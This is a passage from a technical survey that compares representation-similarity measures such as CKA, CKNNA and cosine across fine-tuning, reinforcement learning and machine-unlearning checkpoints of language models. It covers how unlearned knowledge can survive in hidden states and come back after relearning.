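We can check the guarantee on the three-input example from the first section. Multiplying the second coordinate by 1.1 makes ε exactly 0.05, and r is 1.33. The guaranteed minimum CKA is then 0.992, and the actual CKA is 0.998.

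The guaranteed CKA is lower than necessary when many directions carry similar variance. Using the exact value of ‖K‖ in step 3 replaces δ with 2ε√(P/r) + ε²√P, where P is the participation ratio from the previous section. For 16 equal directions and ε = 0.10, this raises the guaranteed CKA from 0.28 to 0.97.

The bound also gives the minimum distance the hidden states must have moved to produce a given CKA. For a CKA of 0.42, the top of the range cited in the noise study, ε must be at least 0.38/√r. If the stable rank r is 4, the hidden states must have moved by at least 19 per cent of their overall size.

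A very small centred distance implies high CKA, so measuring CKA as well adds little. But CKA can also be high when the distance is large, as the rotated checkpoint showed. CKA adds most when the distance is large, because the relations between inputs may or may not have survived.

CKA ignores rotation and scale, so the same guarantee holds if ε is the distance left after the best rotation and rescaling. This helps to explain a result in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024). They adjusted artificial data to reach chosen combinations of scores against recordings from monkeys' brains, and found that a high Procrustes similarity forced CKA to be high, but not the reverse. Harvey and colleagues had earlier linked the two measures through the ranks of the matrices. For a layer of rank 4 and ε = 0.05, their inequality guarantees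 only that CKA is at least 0.25.

### Reading a low cosine beside CKA

A rotation can lower the cosine without affecting CKA. When CKA is exactly 1, a low cosine is evidence of a rotation, because the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, so a rotation and a uniform scaling turn one set of centred states into the other. When CKA is high but below 1, inferring a rotation from a low cosine can be badly wrong.

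Suppose one coordinate accounts for 17 per cent of a layer's variance and 100 other directions share the rest equally. Further training keeps that coordinate but replaces the values in the other 100 directions with unrelated ones of the same variance. The mean centred cosine falls to about 0.14, but CKA is still 0.81. The layer has not been rotated, and Procrustes similarity, the proper test for rotation, is only 0.17.

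The cause is again CKA's squaring of the variances. Cloos and colleagues derived approximations for a checkpoint in which noise of equal variance replaces principal component k:

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²
Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

where λᵢ is the variance of component i. In their experiments, artificial data could reach a CKA near 1 before it contained the task information in the original recordings. They found no single threshold for a good score, because the value needed varied with both the measure and the dataset.

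*Contravariance Theory* appears to contradict them, since it argues that a high CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity. The two results are compatible if "high" means close enough to 1, and even a CKA of 0.99 may not be close enough when a few directions carry most of the variance.

A low CKA proves that the relations between inputs changed, because the centred Gram matrices can no longer be proportional. But the noise paper goes too far in calling it definitive evidence of a fundamental alteration. In a layer with 100 directions of equal variance, stretching one direction tenfold lowers CKA to 0.20, within the range the paper cites for noisy training, although the other 99 directions are unchanged and the mean centred cosine is about 0.84. Distant outliers and irrelevant noise can also produce low values, as the previous section showed.

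Something similar could have happened in the noise study's sentiment models. Fine-tuning on clean labels probably spreads positive and negative reviews far apart along one direction, and wrong labels could shrink that separation. CKA would then fall sharply without a general reorganisation of the hidden states. Recomputing CKA after removing the direction that separates the classes would test this.

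### Large averages and large coordinates

A high cosine can be just as misleading as a low one. Suppose the average hidden state is the same in both checkpoints and A times as long as a typical input's deviation from it. If the deviations are at right angles to the average and have a cosine of c with each other across the checkpoints, the plain cosine is

(A² + c) / (A² + 1)

With A = 5 and unrelated deviations (c = 0), it is 0.96, which is about the lowest value that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reported without centring.

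A few coordinates often account for most of the problem. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the cosine between randomly chosen tokens within each of four language models and calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to it. They also removed the largest contributor and checked how well the remaining coordinates predicted which pairs had been similar.

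| Model and layer | Average cosine between random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% |

The averages in the table are a useful baseline for comparing checkpoints. If further training shuffled the hidden states among the tokens in XLNet's layer 11, the mean cosine between old and new states would still be about 0.98. A reported cosine between checkpoints therefore needs to be compared with the cosine between different inputs in one checkpoint.

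Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish two ways in which a coordinate can dominate. A coordinate with a large but nearly constant value raises every cosine by a similar amount, and centring removes this effect. A coordinate whose value varies widely between inputs also determines which pairs look similar, and its influence remains after centring. The coordinates they found were both far from zero and highly variable.

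CKA is more sensitive than cosine to a coordinate with high variance. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, after centring, the largest coordinate carried about 9 per cent of the variance on average, with a range of 1 to 17 per cent across models. If 100 other directions share the rest equally, a coordinate with 9 per cent of the variance accounts for about half the weight in CKA, and one with 17 per cent accounts for four fifths.

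### Massive activations

Some of the largest hidden-state values occur only at particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B has values of up to about 2,600 in two fixed coordinates, compared with a median of 0.2. These values appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, from layer 2 to about layer 30, and hardly vary with the text. Setting four of them to zero in one layer reduced average accuracy from 69 to 37 per cent. Replacing them with their averages left accuracy unchanged, so they act as constants.

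Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved what such a token does to the state matrix. Let M be its squared length, R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α the weighted average of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between another token and the massive one. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

When M is much larger than R, nearly all the matrix's squared size lies in one direction and its stable rank is close to 1. In the middle layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the bound almost equalled the measured value. The effect appeared after about 1,000 training steps and lasted for the rest of training.

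Centring can make this problem worse. Suppose every text has 100 tokens and the first token's state is 1,000 times as long as the others, which is within the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report. The average state is then ten times as long as an ordinary one, and centring subtracts this average from every state. If further training keeps the first token's state and replaces the other 99 with unrelated ones, the plain cosine for the replaced states is close to 0, but their centred cosine is about 0.99. CKA is also almost exactly 1, so neither centred measure detects that 99 per cent of the states have changed.

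CKA can also be low when only the first token has changed, as the previous section showed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) tracks how massive activations keep developing during pre-training and links their growth to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Shivagunde and colleagues included every token position, and they report in their main text that CKA is lowest in the middle layers, where massive activations usually occur. Their low values may therefore partly reflect differences at the first token. Recomputing CKA without that token would test this.

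Using only the last token of each prompt usually avoids this problem. But in Mistral-7B and several other models, massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and", so if the prompts end differently, some of their last tokens could have massive activations while others don't.

*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that large coordinates can be misleading. It compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B, the larger model used to train it in the study. Before this training, CKA between their middle layers was already 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5 per cent of a set of mathematics problems and the larger solved 82.9 per cent. Because the models have different widths, the cosine was computed after fitting a projection. Leaving out the 1 per cent of coordinates with the largest average values reduced this cosine from 0.88 to 0.29. It also changed which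 layers CKA matched, and CKA between the last layers was then only 0.38.

During training on hidden states alone, the cosine similarity rose from 0.97 to 0.98 while the smaller model's score fell from 46 to 11 per cent. When the large coordinates were left out of the training objective, the final score was even lower, at 5.6 per cent compared with 11.3. This suggests that a coordinate can distort a similarity score and still matter for the model's performance.

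Two checkpoints of one model are especially likely to share their large coordinates. In the same study, a reasoning model and a version given further reinforcement learning shared 93 per cent of their largest coordinates. The size of the effect also depends on the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B had values of around 8,000, and in models of this kind one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. Llama-3-8B had values of 30 to 40, and explaining that much variance took hundreds of components.

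Researchers have tried two main remedies. Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarities between words closer to human judgements. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five coordinates with the highest variance from both state matrices before computing CKA. Standardising makes CKA sensitive to rotation, as the lineage tests showed, but this matters less when the two checkpoints share coordinates. Dividing both checkpoints' states by the first checkpoint's standard deviations preserves changes in scale between them.

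Neither remedy should replace the original measurement, because the large coordinates may be part of what changed. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate the cosine usually had no matching influence on a model's predictions. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traced last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs to a useful heuristic of predicting common words. Reporting the cosine and CKA with and without the largest coordinates shows how much each score depends on them.

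## Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at equal task scores

The noisy and low-rank models in the previous section differed in accuracy as well as in their hidden states. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, avoided that complication by training one model on the same questions with two methods and comparing checkpoints that had reached similar accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, the two training losses are

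supervised loss = −E[log π(y|x)], with y from the examples
reinforcement loss = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y from the model

Here A is the answer's score relative to the model's other answers to the same question, so wrong answers usually get a negative weight.

The group trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of runs under different settings. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their scores. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and no penalty kept the model close to the original. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in mathematics,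 where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a steep drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

### CKNNA on Wikipedia paragraphs

A benchmark score can fall because the model has picked up a new answer format, without any loss of ability. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared hidden states, using random Wikipedia paragraphs as the probe set because they had nothing to do with the training tasks. They chose checkpoints with similar accuracy on the new task and measured each one's similarity to the original model with CKNNA. It was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. (The figure's caption calls the score CKA.)

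*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) introduced CKNNA. It starts from the centred Gram matrices K and L, as CKA does, and a chosen number of neighbours k. Let α(i, j) be 1 if input j is among the k nearest neighbours of input i in both state matrices being compared, and 0 otherwise. An input does not count as its own neighbour. Then

S(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ
CKNNA = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) S(L, L))

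Because CKNNA compares only nearest neighbours, it can fall to 0 while CKA stays close to 1. Suppose a layer of width 2 holds eight paragraphs, four on each of two subjects. The first coordinate is 10 for one subject and −10 for the other. Within each subject, the second coordinate is 3 for two paragraphs and −3 for the other two. With k = 1, each paragraph's neighbour is the one with identical coordinates. If further training makes one paragraph with a 3 and one with a −3 swap positions within each subject, no paragraph keeps its neighbour, so CKNNA is 0. But CKA is 640,000/645,184 = 0.99, because the unchanged difference between subjects dominates both Gram matrices. Conversely, CKNNA can stay at 1 when a whole cluster moves, as the earlier example of three clusters showed.

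The formula has two versions that can give very different scores. In the original, S(K, K) includes all the neighbours in the first checkpoint and S(L, L) all those in the second, so a lost neighbour lowers the score. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that weighting all pairs equally turns CKNNA into the share of neighbours in common, which is true only of this version. If all neighbouring pairs had similar dot products, a score of 0.56 would mean that the checkpoints shared about 56 per cent of their neighbours. Shenfeld and colleagues print a version that restricts all three sums to the shared neighbours. A lost neighbour then drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the eight-paragraph example gives 0/0.

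The score also depends on k. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found that CKNNA rose steadily with k, while the ranking of models barely changed. *RL's Razor* does not give k, the layer, the number of paragraphs or the training task behind its two scores, so the order of the two methods is more informative than the size of the gap. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) states that CKNNA becomes CKA once every other input counts as a neighbour, but this is true only for versions of CKA that leave out each input's dot product with itself. Ordinary linear CKA includes these products, so in the three-input example with the second coordinate tripled, it is 0.60, while CKNNA with k = 2 is 0.33.

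### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out which kind of change goes with forgetting. That was too many for a language model, so they built a three-layer network with 512 and 256 units in its hidden layers. They pre-trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. The digit task was based on parity, so any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

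Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. Supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary labels, which in one version were 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Sweeping the learning rate and saving checkpoints during training gave about 500 networks per method.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs from the new task:

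KL = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))

The KL divergence is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original gave often. Suppose that for an image of a 4, any even digit counts as correct, and the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. One fine-tuned network gives each even digit 0.198 and each odd digit 0.002. Another gives 0.95 to the digit 0, 0.01 to each of the other even digits and 0.002 to each odd digit. Both fine-tuned networks are right 99 per cent of the time, but the KL divergence is 0.43 for the first and 2.09 for the second.

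The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in a quadratic fit across all training methods. L1 is the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, and L2 is the Euclidean distance.

| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the models exchanged | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
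| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Hidden states, L2 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, L1 | 0.52 |

Direct hidden-state distance predicted forgetting poorly across training methods because the same distance could accompany different amounts of forgetting, depending on the method. It might still predict forgetting well within a single method.

Two further experiments support the role of KL divergence. In the first, the group calculated the labels that would make the network fully accurate with the least KL divergence, which preserve the original model's relative probabilities for the correct digits. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the second, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of accuracy and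 forgetting. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give rather than from the algorithm. Training a model on its own correct answers mostly shifts probability between answers that were already likely, whereas training on outside examples can move it far from its original distribution.

The results do not show that CKNNA predicts forgetting better than direct distance. The comparison of predictors did not include CKNNA or any other relational measure. The group computed CKNNA on Qwen and the hidden-state distances on the digit network, so no checkpoint has both scores. The gap between 0.94 and 0.56 does not measure predictive power either, since any measure that rose more under supervised fine-tuning would fit it equally well. Euclidean distance between the same Qwen checkpoints might show a similar gap. A fair test would be to compute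 CKA and CKNNA for the digit networks and fit the same quadratic curve.

The relation between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in larger models. In the Qwen experiments, R² fell to 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. *TMS* (2026) also found that forgetting rose steadily with KL divergence, and that GRPO produced low values of both. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that the relation does not always hold, although reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), forgetting increased with KL divergence on one dataset but often decreased with it on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six data points.

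Kaplan and colleagues penalised KL divergence, which reduced forgetting, direct distance and neighbourhood change. However, they did not test reinforcement learning, and because all three measures fell together, we cannot tell which of the other two causes the forgetting.

### Direct distances under the two methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics questions with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models learned from answers that a larger model wrote either with or without its extended reasoning mode.

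The group compared hidden states directly, using a measure they call PCA shift. At each layer, they projected the states onto two principal directions and averaged them over the inputs. They then averaged over the layers and took the distance between the results for the original and trained models. This is a two-dimensional version of the mean shift, which centring removes, so their result is not a replication of the CKNNA result. Both studies did find less change after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies in per cent alongside the shifts.

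| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Non-reasoning accuracy | Mathematics shift | Non-reasoning shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 8.5 | 36.9 |
| Supervised, extended reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, no extended reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 | 21.4 | 113.7 |

Huan and colleagues link the smaller shifts to better retention. Their figures for non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, do not support this link. On these tasks, reinforcement learning and supervised training on extended reasoning produced almost equal shifts, but the accuracies differed by 32 points. Another model shifted three times as far but was more accurate than the supervised model trained on extended reasoning. Shifts in opposite directions at different layers can also cancel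 in the average, so a small PCA shift does not rule out large movements at individual layers.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also uses the original model's coordinates as its reference. Reinforcement learning alone left the hidden states largely within the region the original model used, while supervised fine-tuning moved them out of it. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning did not return them to that region, so the result depends on the starting checkpoint as well as the training method.

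Reinforcement learning can move hidden states far from where they began. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by GRPO. The cosine similarity between their hidden states was 0.987 at layer 1 but 0.489 at layer 28, an angle of about 61 degrees. The comparison had no supervised model trained on the same questions, so it cannot reverse the ranking of the two methods by how far they move hidden states.

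### CKA before and after reinforcement learning

The highest relational scores are in *PRISM*, by Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026). They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters in two stages, first on about 27 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and science, and then with reinforcement learning. Linear CKA between the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning was at least 0.999 at every layer on Wikipedia, web text and mathematics questions, even though the models solved more problems afterwards. Across the first stage, CKA on the mathematics questions was 0.63 in one model's final layer and 0.41 in a late layer of another.

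The high CKA after reinforcement learning may reflect the size of the update more than the method. In the two models whose weights the group compared, the first stage had changed the weights 370 to 580 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The printed formula also has no centring step, and without one a large average state can push CKA close to 1 by itself. For example, if the average is five times as long as a typical deviation from it and the deviations are spread equally over 16 directions, the score is 0.9999 even when the deviations in the two checkpoints are unrelated. The low values after the first stage suggest that the average did not dominate in every layer, or that the code did centre the states.

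*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that CKA can depend heavily on the probe set. The paper compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO training on grade-school mathematics problems. CKA between the two checkpoints stayed above 0.9 at every layer on problems of that kind, but fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers on requests that involved tools. The paper links this drop to a greater tendency to invent tool calls after reasoning training.

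CKA could drop on the tool requests even if their hidden states moved no farther than those of other inputs. If the requests are worded alike, their hidden states differ little from one another, so the same amount of movement changes their relations more. Reporting the centred relative distance beside CKA would show whether larger movement or similar wording explains the drop. The drop also shows that the CKNNA of 0.94 on Wikipedia paragraphs doesn't establish that relations between other inputs stayed similar.

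### Differences between repeated runs

A score for one trained checkpoint is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two runs of the same training would be. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this on Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, comparing sparse autoencoder features rather than using direct distance or CKA. They used an autoencoder trained on the original model to convert the states at two layers into features. For each checkpoint, they then listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together. The distance between two checkpoints was the fraction of all listed pairs that appeared on only one of the two lists.

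| Training | Distance from the original | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| GRPO | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model much farther from the original than the fine-tuned models were from one another. After GRPO, the trained models were no farther from the original than from one another. Chen and colleagues conclude only that they did not detect a change from GRPO, because the comparison cannot rule out a change that all the runs share. The two methods also trained different numbers of weights for different numbers of steps, so the table does not compare them at equal strength. Measuring CKNNA between repeated runs of each method would provide the same run-to-run baseline for the scores of 0.94 and 0.56.

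## A model made to forget and then retrained

The previous section treated forgetting as a side effect of learning something else, but in machine unlearning it is the goal. An engineer trains a model further so that it loses chosen material, such as private records, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without that material, but retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much. When engineers use cheaper methods, a short round of further training, known as relearning, often restores what the model seemed to have lost.

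*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's original, unlearned and relearned checkpoints to find out whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. The forget set is the material to be removed, and the retain set is the material the model should keep.

### Principal components, CKA and Fisher information

Two of the group's four tools use principal components. Let c₁ be the direction in which a layer's centred states vary most in the original model, and c₂ the direction of next greatest variance. PCA similarity is the cosine between c₁ and the corresponding direction in the later checkpoint. PCA shift follows the average state along c₁ and c₂. If m is the mean shift at a layer, the average state moves by m · c₁ and m · c₂, and over L layers

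mean PCA distance = (1/L) Σ √((m · c₁)² + (m · c₂)²)

Huan and colleagues averaged over layers before taking the distance, so opposite shifts could cancel. Here they cannot.

Both tools depend on the coordinates, as direct distances do, although PCA similarity ignores a shift that all inputs share. CKA is the only relational measure of the four. Fisher information does not compare hidden states at all. For each weight w, it averages the squared gradient of the log-probability,

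F = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²]

and so measures how strongly the output depends on that weight.

The three-input example separates the first three tools:

| Change to the three states | PCA similarity | PCA distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (3, 4) added | 1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

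Between the last two rows, the second coordinate replaces the first as the direction of greatest variance. PCA similarity drops from 1 to 0, though the states have hardly changed. A low PCA similarity is therefore hard to interpret when the two leading components have similar variance.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with two models. They trained Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. They used six main methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and two variants add a term that protects performance on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), with or without such a term, treats the forget set as answers to avoid. The sixth method trains the model on random labels. They made either a single removal request or a sequence of 6 to 100, applying each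 request to the model produced by the previous one.

After a single unlearning request to Yi-6B, PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 in all layers, though PCA similarity dipped slightly in the early and final ones. Relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. CKA can show little of this recovery. The angle whose cosine is CKA obeys the triangle inequality, so if the unlearned and relearned models each have a CKA of 0.999 with the original, their CKA with each other is at least 0.996.

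A hundred requests did far more damage. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B. The model's original accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned | Mean PCA distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
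| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy on the retain set also collapsed at all three learning rates, and recovered only at the two lower ones. CKA stayed high at the lower rates and returned towards 1 after relearning. At the highest rate it fell close to 0 in most layers and stayed there. Fisher information fell by several orders of magnitude in the middle and deep layers and also stayed low. On Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent at high learning rates brought CKA close to 0 in the last layers, while NPO kept it much higher.

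Xu and colleagues conclude that a large PCA distance before relearning predicts a failure to recover. The table supports this, but not when different methods are compared. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56, and relearning brought accuracy to 77.2 per cent. NPO at a higher learning rate produced a distance of 1.26, but accuracy recovered to only 43.6 per cent.

Relearning itself may also have caused some of the apparent irreversibility. After six requests at the highest rate, the Yi-6B model trained with gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set still scored 77.0 per cent on the forget set. Relearning on the forget set lowered that score to 61.6 per cent. Gentler relearning might have recovered more from the models that the group classed as irreversible.

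### How accuracy can fall while relations survive

The simplest explanation is a change in how the model converts its hidden states into token scores. Its last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, so changing W alone can make every answer wrong while CKA stays at 1 in every earlier layer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Suppose the states carry the sensitive information along a direction v, and Wv has the same value for every token. Moving a state along v then adds the same constant to every score, which cancels when the model converts the scores to probabilities. The output therefore doesn't depend on the position along v, but the hidden state still contains it. To look for such information, they trained a separate decoder on each layer of several unlearned models, using 80 per cent of the forget set's questions, and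 tested it on the rest. When asked the year of an event in a news story, one model trained with NPO gave 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. A decoder could learn some answers from related questions in its own training data, so its results need to be compared with those from a model that never saw the material.

Another possible explanation is a shared shift. If unlearning adds the same long vector to every final state, it raises the scores of the same tokens for every input, and the model may output the same wrong token each time. Accuracy would then collapse on both the forget and retain sets, as it did in Yi-6B, but CKA at that layer would not change. Subtracting the mean shift from the unlearned model's states and measuring accuracy again would test this.

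*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) reports a comparable case in LLaVA, a model that accepts text and images. Unlearning on text alone cut the rate of harmful responses to images from 86 to 1 per cent, but CKA on harmful images was still 0.95.

### What recovery proves about the knowledge

Recovery after relearning on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because the model may have learned it again. After relearning, accuracy in some of the Yi-6B runs reached 83.8 per cent, above the original 78.9. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the model's representations, but another pass over the same text would also explain the gain.

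They therefore also retrained on other data. The table shows results for a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to 0 after 100 requests. The amounts are relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of relearning data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
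| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model the missing abstracts and code, so the model must have kept much of what it needed. But what it kept may have been general skill in language and programming, which would help even with an abstract it had never seen. Only the accuracy of a model trained without the forget set would show how much of the 65.7 per cent depended on the removed documents.

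Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a stricter test. They divided the facts into two sets with as little overlap in content as possible, made Llama-3.1-8B forget both, retrained it on the first and tested it on the second. On questions about cyberattacks, a standard unlearning method lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, and retraining raised it to 54.6 per cent. The retraining did not repeat the tested facts, so the recovery is much harder to explain as new learning.

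CKA may overstate how completely a layer has returned after relearning. Xiao and colleagues tracked the outputs of the feed-forward blocks along each principal component. Unlearning had mainly changed the directions of largest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Smaller directions recovered much less. The group's approximation for a direction of variance σ² after T steps is

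share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. When a direction of variance 100 has recovered by 95 per cent, one of variance 1 has recovered by only 3 per cent. The earlier layer with one direction of variance 100 and 99 of variance 1 had a CKA of 0.99 even with all 99 small directions replaced. CKA could therefore return almost to 1 while half the layer's variance remained altered.

A restored CKA at one layer also does not show that the knowledge had stayed there. Relearning changes weights throughout the network, and the information may have survived in the weights of an earlier layer. Activation patching is a better way to locate it. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copied an unlearned model's hidden states at one layer into the original model and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They divided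 this by the fall they measured when they copied in states from a model trained without the forget set. The resulting score, averaged over layers and examples, is 0 if the knowledge is intact and 1 if it is as absent as in the model trained without the forget set.

One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on questions about names, book titles and biographical details. So the hidden states still contained the answers to most of the questions.

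### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Lee and colleagues also tested how well 20 measures could distinguish 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. CKA came last, with an area under the curve of 0.648, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activation patching scored 0.971. For CKA, they compared each model with one trained without the forget set. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with the original model, so this result doesn't directly test their use of CKA.

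CKA was the most stable measure when the models were compressed to 4 bits (0.997), but the least stable under relearning (0.013). The second figure is less damning than it looks. If relearning changes the score by Δᵤ in the unlearned model and by Δᵣ in the reference model that never saw the forget set, stability is

1 − |Δᵤ − Δᵣ| / (|Δᵤ| + |Δᵣ|)

This is 0 whenever the two changes have opposite signs, however small they are. The reference model's CKA with itself starts at 1, so its score can only fall, while relearning may raise a damaged model's score by bringing it closer to the reference. The low figure therefore does not show that CKA changed much.

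Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made the comparison on image classifiers that were made to forget one of ten classes. They trained ten reference networks without that class. The table shows CKA with those networks alongside two tests of recovery: a linear probe trained on all ten classes, and relearning from five images of the forgotten class until accuracy on it reached 90 per cent. Before relearning, all four unlearned networks had an output accuracy of 0 on the class.

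| Network | CKA on the forgotten class | Probe accuracy on that class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 98.2% | – |
| Trained without the class | 0.80 | 45.1% | 44–48, in 7 of 10 networks |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70.2% | 15–16, in 2 of 3 runs |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 74.7% | not reached |

A probe identified the class 45 per cent of the time in networks that had never trained on it, and most of those networks could learn it from five images, so neither kind of recovery proves that knowledge survived unless it is compared with such a network. Among the unlearned networks, CKA did not track recovery. Amnesiac had by far the lowest CKA score and the highest probe accuracy, so scrambling the relations had not erased the class. SCRUB relearned fastest, but its accuracy on the other nine classes fell to 0. Its probe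 accuracy also varies between studies, with *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reporting about 75 per cent.

These results count against treating low CKA with the original model as a sign of successful unlearning. One version of the unlearning score in *POUR* (2025) rewards 1 − CKA with the original on the forget set, although it also requires high CKA on the retain set. Another version rewards similarity to a network trained without the forgotten data. But *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a model can unlearn successfully without becoming any closer to such a network than the original was. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) adds that a symmetric score cannot distinguish lost features from newly gained ones. For one architecture in that paper, separate networks trained without the data had fairly low CKA with one another, so a single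 network was a poor reference.

### The choice of inputs

CKA over general text can miss a local change almost entirely. Suppose a probe set has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 concern the removed subject, and the states spread evenly over 16 directions. If unlearning replaces those 100 states with unrelated ones of the same length, X'Y keeps 99 per cent of its size and CKA is 0.99² = 0.98. CKA on the 100 inputs alone is about 0.14. Measuring the direct distance for each input would also reveal the change, since the 100 states would have moved by about 1.4 times their length and the others not at all.

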